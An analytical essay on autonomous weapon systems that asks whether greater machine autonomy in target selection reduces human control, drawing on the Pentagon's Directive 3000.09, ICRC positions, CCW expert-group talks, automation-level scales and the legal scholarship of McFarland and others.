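# Weapon Autonomy and Human Control: Does More of One Mean Less of the Other?

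## What an autonomous weapon does between activation and impact

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. People disagree about whether such weapons reduce human control over force. Suppose a commander wants to use artillery to stop a column of tanks on the far side of a hill. Nobody can redirect or stop an unguided shell after it is fired, so if the tanks drive off while it is in the air, it lands on whatever has taken their place. A target-seeking shell scans the ground with sensors near the end of its flight and attacks only if the readings match those of a tank. Many participants in the debate hold that the commander has less control with the target-seeking shell because a machine picked the vehicle. The United States took the other side in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, arguing that even functions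 that take control away from an operator "could better effect human intentions and avoid accidents".

Governments debate autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its member states have met on the subject since 2014. In 2017 they replaced their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) (Congressional Research Service, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). States adopt the group's reports by consensus, so one government can hold up a text that all the others accept.

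### One attack, stage by stage

Officers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces machine involvement in that sequence to 1943, when the US Navy first used a torpedo that homed in on the sound of submarines. The dispute over control covers a longer sequence, which starts before anyone has found a target and continues after the explosion.

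An attack starts with an objective. The commander might want to stop the column before it reaches a bridge and leave the village beside the road standing. That result and its limits are the commander's intent. Software can collect and sort reports at this stage, but a person decides what the attack is for.

Next comes the choice of weapon. A person makes it, perhaps with a computer's list of options, and it settles how much a machine will do later. The main kinds of munition are these:

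- An unguided munition, such as a plain shell or bomb, goes where its release sent it.
- A munition guided to a point, such as a GPS-guided bomb, steers itself to coordinates that a person supplied, whatever stands there.
- A munition locked onto a chosen target, such as a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, follows the one object that a person picked out.
- A munition that searches for a class of target attacks an object because it matches a stored description, for instance that of an armoured vehicle.
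- A loitering munition stays in the air over an area until a target appears; some wait for an operator to choose it, while the maker of Israel's Harpy describes that weapon as fully autonomous.

Someone with the authority to do so then approves the attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties that bear directly on this decision. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions means taking feasible steps to spare civilians when planning and carrying out the attack. A computer can estimate a blast radius or flag a school on the map, but it cannot owe any of these duties. The GGE concluded in 2019 that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals,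 "not machines".

The person who approves firing an unguided shell has to judge what will be at a certain place when it lands. With a target-seeking shell, the approver must also judge how the sensors will sort vehicles that nobody has seen yet. The United States and six other countries have proposed draft articles to the GGE that would require combatants who rely on an autonomous function in this way to do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance was lawful could depend on how well the function was likely to perform, what the alternatives were and how urgent the situation was.

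Launch is often, but not always, the last thing a person does in an attack, and some weapons do the launching themselves. CNAS describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States fielded in 1979. After a person activated it, the mine sat anchored to the ocean floor, with a sonar that ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, possibly much later. Air-defence systems in their automatic modes likewise fire only after they have detected and selected an incoming missile. "Activation" is therefore a better word than "launch" for the moment when the machine takes over, and the order of the stages after activation varies between weapons.

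Some weapons search for a target after activation, unlike an unguided shell or a GPS-guided bomb. The person's part in the search is to set limits beforehand on its area, duration and targets. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship and, if it found nothing there, began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached since launch. A later American weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers whose signatures matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

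The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires such limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

Most of the argument is about target selection, which in many attacks happens twice. The commander behind the hill selects a column of tanks, and the target-seeking shell then selects one tank in it. With the American CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, a person likewise chooses a group of vehicles. The bomb guides itself over the group and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle using its own laser and infrared sensors.

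During engagement the munition closes on the target and detonates. No decisions remain for the unguided shell at this stage, but a person can still intervene with other weapons if the design allows it, for example through a data link. CNAS notes that a link would have made LOCAAS more expensive and created new vulnerabilities.

A weapon's effects can outlast the impact. A shell that fails to explode stays dangerous to whoever finds it, and a mine that has met no target stays armed. People decide whether to strike again and whether to clear the ground. A weapon can destroy or disable itself only if someone built it to do so.

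### Where the directive and the Red Cross draw the line

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets" and no operator has to do anything more. Weapons that an operator can override also count, as long as they do not need the operator's input to continue. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may automate tasks such as finding and tracking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack.

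Whether the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is a general class. The target-seeking shell is therefore semi-autonomous when fired at the column that the commander picked out, and autonomous when fired into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, though nothing inside it has changed. CNAS describes the difference as one of order. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses the target after a person activates it. The directive does not cover the unguided shell or mines, so it would not cover CAPTOR, a mine that CNAS's history counts as an autonomous weapon.

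One weakness in the directive's wording is that it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do ("can select") but semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do ("is intended to only engage"). The directive classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock onto a target only after launch, provided crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the probability that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends partly on how crews behave, and it does not guarantee that the missile will engage only those targets. The label also determines whether a weapon needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Autonomous weapons need this approval unless they fall under an exemption, such as the one for operator-supervised defence of ships and bases against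 incoming missiles. Purely semi-autonomous weapons do not.

American officials chose this approach deliberately. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a working paper for the GGE, explains that the definitions came from examining existing weapons and do not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. On this view, what matters legally is how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. The paper quotes the original 2012 directive, which used the term "human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but the change is smaller than it looks because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new version defines an operator as a person.

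It is uncertain whether the 2023 version is still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and calls for a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the 2023 text was still current at that point. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) was still urging an update to the definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September. News coverage since then has not reported a replacement, but the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did in April when it approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

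The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that acts as a guardian of IHL, uses a different definition. Its 2021 position describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon itself triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as indicating a target. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

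That definition does not depend on whether the commander had a particular column in mind. The target-seeking shell seems to qualify in both of its uses, and so does a mine. Two negotiators can therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree on whether it is autonomous, because one uses the ICRC's definition and the other uses the Pentagon's. The GGE's definition, provisionally agreed in November 2024 and still under negotiation in 2026, covers a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. The Congressional Research Service considers this close to the American definition because both are based on the operator's role rather than the technology.

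### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms in this debate describes the person's role. A person is "in the loop" when the system performs a task and then waits for a human action before it continues, and "on the loop" when the system runs through the sequence by itself while the person watches and can abort it. The Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis have automatic on-the-loop modes for raids with more incoming missiles than a crew could handle, and the directive's term for such weapons is "operator-supervised". "Out of the loop" is a looser term that generally refers to a weapon that searches, selects and engages with nobody able to intervene.

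The directive sets a broad standard of human judgment and a procedure for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including fully autonomous weapons. As CNAS points out, it does not require a person in or on the loop, though some readers think it requires one throughout.

Phrases like "in the loop" and "out of the loop" don't specify which stage of an attack they describe. A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at an enemy aircraft is in the loop while choosing the target and out of it a moment later. A gunner who has fired an unguided shell is just as unable to intervene, yet hardly anyone would call the gunner out of the loop. The official American statements of 2026 also leave the stage unspecified. The revised targeting doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV reports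 that a Pentagon official, asked about this, replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions the Pentagon counts as critical.

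## The claim that more autonomy means less human control

The inverse claim is that the more a weapon does by itself, the less control humans have. People who make this claim seldom specify which decisions they mean or what they are comparing the weapon with. The claim has at least three readings, and different evidence would count against each.

The claim could be true by definition, if "autonomous" means that no person controls how the weapon selects and engages targets. Nobody could then find a counterexample, because a weapon under human control would not count as autonomous. Someone could refute this reading only by showing that it doesn't match how people use the words, because informed speakers call the same weapon both autonomous and controlled.

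The claim could also be true when everything else stays equal. In that case, giving the machine one more task in the same attack with the same weapon would always leave the person with less control. A single such comparison in which control stayed level or rose would refute the claim, provided that both sides agreed on how to measure control.

The claim could instead describe a pattern across the weapons that armed forces own, in which users have less control over the more autonomous weapons. One exception would show that the pattern does not always hold, but showing that it does not usually hold would require scoring a large and representative set of weapons for both autonomy and control.

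The definition of autonomy does not make the claim true. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that an operator can override, and critics of autonomy use the term similarly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep a draft provision that requires human judgement and control over the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems. If autonomy ruled out control by definition, no state could meet that requirement. A definition would also do little to help a government judge whether a particular weapon was likely to hit the wrong target.

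### The best argument for the claim

The like-for-like reading has a serious argument behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Control over an attack includes deciding what the weapon hits, when and where.
2. An autonomous weapon settles some of this after activation, by comparing sensor readings with a target profile.
3. The user does not decide what the weapon settles, and may not find out until afterwards.
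4. The user therefore decides less, and knows less about the attack, than someone who picks the target in person.

If every further task that the machine takes over leaves the user with less to decide, control falls as autonomy rises.

The ICRC's 2021 definition, under which the user may not know the specific target, already contained most of these steps. Its August 2026 paper gives an example of the harm that could follow. If soldiers used a civilian bus for transport, it would be a lawful target for as long as they used it, but it might be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon struck. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to become civilian between activation and strike. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people,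 and to keep the draft ban on using any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, puts more emphasis on the trend toward greater autonomy. In *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, it asked states to keep the scope of their talks broad enough to address the "problems and dangers of increasing autonomy in weapons systems". It argued that states should reject "the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control in the use of force.

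In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organization Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate, through papers it circulated from 2013. Roff and Moyes write in *Meaningful Human Control* that Article 36 has called for this control "over individual attacks". This wording is demanding, since a commander who approved a week of strikes in advance would presumably have to show control over each one.

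In these texts, the organizations defend a minimum of human control and worry that growing autonomy will reduce control below it. None of them states outright that more autonomy means less human control. Someone could accept the minimum and still think that a good deal of autonomy is harmless, for instance in a system that only shoots down incoming missiles.

The argument also compares the user of an autonomous weapon only with someone who picks the target in person, so it doesn't show that the user has less control than the user of every simpler weapon. A gunner who fires an unguided shell over a hill doesn't pick out a target at the moment of impact either, and may know nothing about what is there by then.

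The third premise is also open to challenge. A person who sets the target profile, the search area and the time limit has decided something about what the weapon will hit. The United States adds that autonomous weapons give people an unusual degree of opportunity to consider targeting issues during development, because engineers can consider the legal implications when they program how a weapon will behave in a possible combat situation. On this account, some decisions are made earlier and partly by other people. The ICRC does not accept these earlier decisions as a substitute. In a 2019 statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, it wrote that two ideas do not adequately capture the human control that IHL requires. One is that states could satisfy the law by using autonomy to "effectuate the intention of commanders". The other is the "wider loop", a view associated with the Dutch government,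 on which people exercise control mainly when they plan the attack.

### Scales that run from person to machine

Many people picture human control and machine autonomy as opposite ends of one scale. This idea is much older than the debate about autonomous weapons. Its best-known version comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors.

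*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints their ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

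Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, condensed research of this kind into five levels for weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, also gave a verdict on each. Amoroso and Tamburrini then used a slightly modified version of his list to propose rules for a treaty. The levels correspond only approximately to the ten from 1978:

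| Sharkey's level | Nearest levels of 1978 | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal | Default |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | 2–3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve | 4–5 | Unacceptable | Exception, for example when planners have already chosen the target |
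| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable | Exception, for defending occupied sites or vehicles |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | 7–10 | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Sharkey rejects the approval and veto levels mainly because he thinks people under time pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests, a claim that experiments can test. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more permissive about supervised systems, partly because they describe level 4 differently. Their supervisor can override the program's choices and abort the attack, and their definition does not include a short deadline.

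They also reject the idea that one level of human control suits every weapon. Under their proposal, states would have to apply one of the two highest levels unless they had agreed on an exception. Each exception would depend on what the weapon was for, where people used it and how it worked. Defending a base against incoming rockets could justify a lower level. The ability to loiter, learn or act in a swarm would favour a higher level, because it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

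Amoroso and Tamburrini list the levels in order of "decreasing levels of human control and increasing levels of machine control". That ordering isn't evidence that more autonomy means less human control, because scales like these define the person's share of a decision as whatever the computer's share leaves over. The trade-off is built into the scale, so placing weapons on it can't show whether the two quantities really move in opposite directions. The 1978 list also stops measuring who decides at its upper end, since the computer acts by itself at all of levels 7 to 10 and only the amount the person is told varies. Sheridan himself was uneasy about how the list was received. Shneiderman quotes him as remarking in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

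These levels are hard to apply to munitions. Suppose the commander behind the hill picks out the column of tanks and fires several target-seeking shells at it. Each shell selects a tank without human involvement, which puts the attack at level 5. But a person deliberated about the column before anyone fired, which looks like level 1. The level depends on whether "target" means the column or the individual tank, and classification under the Pentagon's directive depends on the same question.

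Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control raise a different difficulty. Sharkey asks that a commander or operator:

- have full awareness of the target area when starting the attack;
- be able to notice and react to changes since it was planned;
- take an active part in the attack;
- have enough time to deliberate;
- have a means of suspending or aborting it quickly.

An unguided shell has no autonomy, yet once it is in the air it fails the last condition and probably the one about reacting to changes. Sharkey could reply that the attack is the whole bombardment, which the commander can halt between rounds. Even so, his conditions go beyond the short definitions of his levels, which cover only who selects and approves the target. Sharkey adds only in his explanation of level 1 that the person must be able to react to changes and abort the attack quickly.

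### Autonomy belongs to functions

One objection to the claim that more autonomy means less human control is that a weapon does not have a single amount of autonomy. In 2000, as Shneiderman recounts, Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Wickens and Sheridan, the co-author of the 1978 list, divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. For example, a heat-seeking missile steers itself toward an aircraft that a pilot chose, so a single number for its autonomy would not show the difference between those stages.

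The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, went further in 2012. According to Schuette's summary in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, the Board's report defined autonomy as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) explains that the Board meant automating a particular function within limits that people had programmed, not computers making independent decisions and acting without control. In briefing slides, the Board recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to define levels of autonomy. One reason, according to War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, was that different writers' proposed levels rarely agreed.

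The Defense Science Board thought that the armed forces used too little autonomy. A memorandum at the front of its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes the value of autonomous systems as extending and complementing human capability, including by reducing the mental load on operators. The Board's point about functions does not depend on this favorable view, and an opponent of autonomous weapons could accept its definition in full.

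The United States applied the same reasoning to weapons in its 2024 submission. It argued against defining autonomous weapons by "levels" of autonomy and wrote that the appropriate amount of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". A computer might do some tasks better than a person, while other tasks should stay with people.

This objection seriously weakens the general claim that more autonomy means less human control. A munition could steer itself, time its own detonation and switch itself off if it finds nothing to attack, all while a person still chooses the target. A contact mine is much simpler, but no person chooses its particular victim. Ranking weapons by their number of autonomous functions would make the munition more autonomous than the mine, and the claim would then imply that people have less control over the munition, which seems backwards.

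Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that some functions matter much more than others. A weapon that selects its own target replaces a person's choice, while one that only steers toward a point a person chose leaves that choice intact. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore focus on the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. They quote a paper by Estonia and Finland that calls the last interaction between person and weapon before the weapon delivers force "the most critical point". The United States disputes their conclusions but agrees that these functions are especially important. It describes reliance on a weapon to select and engage targets as the most important issue autonomy raises, and as something that makes these weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons".

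I think most readers would agree that the reply succeeds, but it changes the claim from "more autonomy means less control" to "more autonomy in selecting and engaging targets means less control over what gets attacked". The dispute no longer covers navigation or most of the other things that a modern munition does automatically. It is now about whether a person can exercise control through the function that selects the target. The United States argues that people can exercise the control that IHL calls for "through software and autonomous functions". Roff and Moyes treat the matter as unsettled, and their list of issues for negotiators includes the extent to which people can program aspects of human control into autonomous technology.

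### Two axes in place of one

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to treating automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale. He thinks designers who do this will assume that they have to give up some of one to get more of the other. He draws them instead as two axes of a chart, so that a device can score high or low on each. A piano has high human control and low automation, while an airbag has the reverse because a crash leaves no time for anyone to intervene. He rates well-designed products such as digital cameras high on both, since they handle much of the technical work while the user decides what to photograph.

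Shneiderman's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows why the distinction might matter. The aircraft's automatic MCAS system was involved in fatal crashes. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Boeing could have given pilots more control without reducing the automation by describing the system in the manual and providing that training.

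Later work has adopted Shneiderman's chart. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents separating the two quantities as his key insight. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) connects the separation with meaningful human control and uses the term "excessive autonomy" only for systems that combine high autonomy with low human control, such as trading algorithms that could destabilize a market before any trader could react. Both passages restate the framework, but neither offers measurements that would test it, and Shneiderman placed his own examples on the chart by judgment.

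The two-axis picture shows that high autonomy and high control are compatible, but the two could still be correlated. Height and weight are separate measurements, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Similarly, more autonomous weapons could tend to be under less human control, even if the same is not true of cameras.

Shneiderman's own examples do little to support the case for autonomous weapons. He places defensive weapons with the airbag, at high automation and low human control, and asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use because the consequences of failure are so serious. He places land mines with mousetraps, at the bottom of both axes. The mine is then a counterexample to the inverse claim, since it combines low automation with low human control. But this holds only if the automation axis measures how sophisticated a device is. If the axis measures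 whether the device or a person determines what gets attacked, the mine belongs at the high end and fits the inverse claim very well.

The choice between one axis and two can also affect what people conclude from an accident. Both Sharkey and Shneiderman mention the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. Sharkey cites it as an example of the errors that can occur when operators have little time to veto an attack, and he would not allow that form of control. Shneiderman counts it among the disasters of excessive autonomy, but under his framework designers could keep the automation and give the crew better means of controlling it. Studies of operators would be needed to find out whether crews could use those means in the seconds available.

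### Five munitions compared

A fair test of the inverse claim has to score autonomy and human influence separately, so that a high score on one does not produce a low score on the other automatically. Autonomy here means autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, following the reply to the functions objection. Human influence covers only what happens after release, and signals that people send during that time are kept apart from limits that they set beforehand. The scores are rough judgments about a generic version of each weapon:

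| Munition | Autonomy in selecting and engaging | Influence by signal after release | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | High: explodes when anything sets it off | None | Location |
| Unguided shell | None | None | Aim point |
| Remotely steered missile | None | High: an operator steers it to the target | Launch point and range |
| Target-seeking shell | Medium: picks a matching vehicle within a small area | None | Aim point, search area, target profile |
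| Loitering munition with an abort command | High: picks matching objects over a wide area | Medium: people can stop it | Search area, duration, target profile |

The claim that more autonomy means less human control would look obvious if the debate were only about contact mines and remotely steered missiles. Once someone arms a contact mine, it operates entirely on its own and nobody can influence it by signal. A remotely steered missile has no autonomy, and its operator guides it throughout its flight.

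The unguided shell does not fit the pattern, because it has no autonomy and yet its users have no influence over it after firing. The loitering munition has more autonomy than the shell and also allows more human influence. So the claim that more autonomy means less human control after launch is not true of every weapon. These five weapons cannot show whether it is usually true, because they were chosen to illustrate a range. The answer might also depend on whether one counts weapon types or rounds fired, since unguided shells would make up a larger share of rounds fired.

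A defender of the claim could object that influence after launch is only part of control. The gunner decided where the unguided shell would land, and a person who settles everything before release has no need to intervene later. This objection is reasonable if the target is a bunker, but weaker if it is a column of moving tanks, because the gunner chose the place but not what would be there when the shell landed. So whether the shell counts for or against the inverse claim depends on whether control over an attack means control over where the shell lands or over what it hits.

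People's influence over the loitering munition after launch comes from the abort command, not from the weapon's autonomy. If engineers removed the data link but kept the sensors and target profile, human control would fall while autonomy in selecting targets stayed the same. They could also add a link to a weapon with no sensors, which would give people influence without adding autonomy. The table shows that autonomy and post-launch influence can coexist in one weapon, but not that one produces the other.

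Matched pairs are a better test of the like-for-like reading. Two loitering munitions might be identical, down to the abort command, except that one waits for an operator to choose the target and the other chooses for itself. The second munition's operator cannot choose the target and can only abort the attack. This is the strongest case for the claim that more autonomy means less control, and here the claim seems right. The operator might choose badly, or the machine might choose more accurately. Either would be a reason to accept less control, but the operator would still have less of it.

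Adding a seeker to the unguided shell, with the same gun, range and column of tanks, doesn't take a decision away from anyone, because nobody was choosing a target in the last seconds of the shell's flight. The seeker replaces chance, since what an unguided shell hits depends on where the tanks happen to be when it arrives. The commander loses some control over the exact point of impact, because the shell may turn toward a vehicle elsewhere in its search area, but gains some control over what kind of object it attacks, to the extent that the sensors work as intended.

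The like-for-like claim is therefore strong where a machine takes over a choice that an informed person would otherwise have made, and doubtful where nobody was making the choice. Much of the disagreement between the United States and its critics may come from making different comparisons. Critics tend to compare the autonomous weapon with an operator who watches the target and decides, while the United States warns that new restrictions would favour existing "dumb" weapons. Accepting both comparisons still leaves open what the commander is supposed to control, a question Roff and Moyes put to negotiators when they asked, "Meaningful human control over what?"

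## Control over the weapon, the decision or the effect

Someone who asks for human control over an attack could mean any of these:

- Control over the weapon: a person directs what the machine physically does, such as where it flies and when it fires.
- Control over the decision: a person considers whether to use force against something, knows enough to consider it properly, and settles the question.
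- Control over the effect: what the attack destroys, and what it spares, depends on what a person wanted.

A soldier who recognises an enemy fighter, aims a rifle and hits the target has control over the weapon, the decision and the effect. But a person can also have control over any one of these without the other two.

In a hypothetical strike, an operator steers a missile by hand to whatever vehicle a computer marks on the screen. The operator stopped checking the marks long ago, and this one is wrong, so the missile destroys a farm truck. The operator controlled the weapon until impact, but hardly made a decision and did not get the intended effect.

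The commander behind the hill might read fresh reports about the tank column, think about the village and order a target-seeking shell, only for the seeker to malfunction and the shell to land in an empty field. The commander would have controlled the decision, but nobody could have steered the shell, and nobody would have got the result they wanted.

People can also control the effect without controlling the weapon or the decision. Suppose a crew sets an air-defence gun to shoot automatically at rockets heading for the base and to ignore rockets that will land in the desert. Nobody moves the gun or decides to shoot at any particular rocket, but the gun does what the crew intended, and it would have done something else if the crew had set different rules. This is control over the effect alone only if each interception counts as a separate use of force. If the whole night's interceptions count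 as one use, a person also controlled the decision, because someone chose to switch the gun on.

### Who corrects the errors

Engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop control. A heater on a timer is open-loop, because it runs for an hour however warm the room gets. A heater with a thermostat is closed-loop, because the thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off. In both cases a person sets the goal and walks away, but only the thermostat corrects errors after that.

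An unguided shell in flight is open-loop, since nothing corrects for a gust of wind or a tank that speeds up. A target-seeking shell is closed-loop because its sensor and computer make corrections. A remotely steered missile is also closed-loop, but a person makes the corrections. Whether control is open-loop or closed-loop can also depend on the period considered. Gunners who watch where an unguided shell lands and adjust the next one are correcting errors across the bombardment, though nobody can correct an individual shell in flight.

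A closed loop corrects only the errors it measures. A thermostat beside a draughty window will overheat the room while keeping its own corner at the right temperature. A seeker measures the gap between where the munition is heading and an object that fits the target profile. If a bus fits that profile, the seeker will steer the munition accurately towards it.

### McFarland's thesis

In *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that people are still in control when a machine makes the corrections. The piece grew out of a roundtable in Melbourne and was published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog. Posts there do not represent the ICRC's position, and the ICRC's own statements are much less favourable to the idea.

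McFarland starts from the fact that people write the software that runs an autonomous weapon. The software contains a process for deciding when to attack and how to respond to changes. That process may differ from the one a person would follow, but people defined it and, unless something malfunctions, it determines everything the weapon does. McFarland concludes that autonomous control is an exercise of human control, whether or not anyone can watch or intervene. On his account, a commander who picks an autonomous weapon is choosing a process that people defined earlier over a decision that someone makes live, not handing a decision to a machine. He accepts that operators might make broader, "more policy-like" decisions and rely on software to apply them, instead of selecting individual targets.

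One difficulty is that the argument covers too much, because the designer of a contact mine also fixed in advance how it would respond to a touch. If a process that people designed is enough for human control, the mine is under human control, and so is every other machine that works as designed. McFarland can accept this because he doesn't claim that every kind of human control is sufficient. He thinks control is meaningful when human or technical measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. His thesis therefore answers the claim that autonomous weapons are by nature beyond human control, but leaves open whether any particular weapon is under enough control.

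It also matters which humans are in control, because the programmer may not know where the weapon will be used and the commander may never have seen the code. McFarland's earlier article, *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), describes some systems as transferring control over legally regulated decisions from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system. Humans can therefore keep control while the person on the battlefield loses some of it. A reader commenting on the blog post asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture corresponds to the judgment that a particular object is a military target.

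A weapon's encoded goal can also differ from its commander's goal. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) borrows McFarland's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that has an "intent", meaning an encoded goal or task, and can act on it. A commander may want to stop a tank column before it reaches a bridge and to leave a village standing. The encoded goal of the shell fired at the column is something like "attack an object with these readings inside this area". If the shell destroys a tank that has already turned back, it meets its encoded goal but does little to achieve the commander's.

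The gap is harder to rule out when a machine can learn. Another reader of the post doubted that programmers could control what a machine learned after they had finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify that its behaviour stayed acceptable, but this left open whether they would need to anticipate every change or only keep changes within limits.

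McFarland (2022) later described a more demanding standard in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, arguing that IHL requires the responsible people to have enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and to be able to affect what the weapon does "as required by changing circumstances". Setting a goal does not by itself give them that information or that ability.

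Setting the goal can still be enough in some attacks, but only if the encoded goal matches what the commander wants, the machine pursues it reliably in that place, and nothing happens before impact that would change the commander's mind. A shell that lands within a minute may well meet the last condition, but a munition that searches for hours is much less likely to, unless someone can call it off.

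### Judgment and control in the American position

The distinction between human judgment and human control is central to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The United States says that this judgment is different from control over the weapon. In its example, an operator has meaningful control over every aspect of a system but exercises little judgment, if any, because he or she is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes that the system recommends.

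The United States thinks automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks so that the operator has time to understand the wider situation. It considers less human involvement more appropriate in some cases. The Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down incoming missiles, can hit them much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

Control over a machine and control over its effect do not always rise and fall together. The paper's most striking example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground by accident and hands it back once the danger has passed. For those few seconds the pilot has less control over the aircraft but more control over the effect, because the pilot wants to stay alive and the system makes that more likely.

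Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a weaker guide to targeting. Hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, so engineers could build in that goal without knowing anything else about the flight. Whether a commander wants to destroy a particular vehicle depends on who is inside it, what is next to it and what has happened since the order. The United States says that an attack on an authorized target could count as an unintended engagement if, for example, the parties had negotiated a cease-fire in the meantime. The weapon would then have hit the target the commander chose after the commander had stopped wanting it hit.

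The United States also argues that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". It points out that the CCW and its protocols are meant to ensure that people use weapons in line with distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, rather than to increase human control as such. It regards control over a weapon as one useful means of ensuring this. People who believe that a machine violates a person's dignity by killing them would disagree, because they care about more than the effect. McFarland suggests in his ICRC post that anyone persuaded by such arguments should ask directly for a minimum of human involvement, without presenting it as a way to keep control of the weapon.

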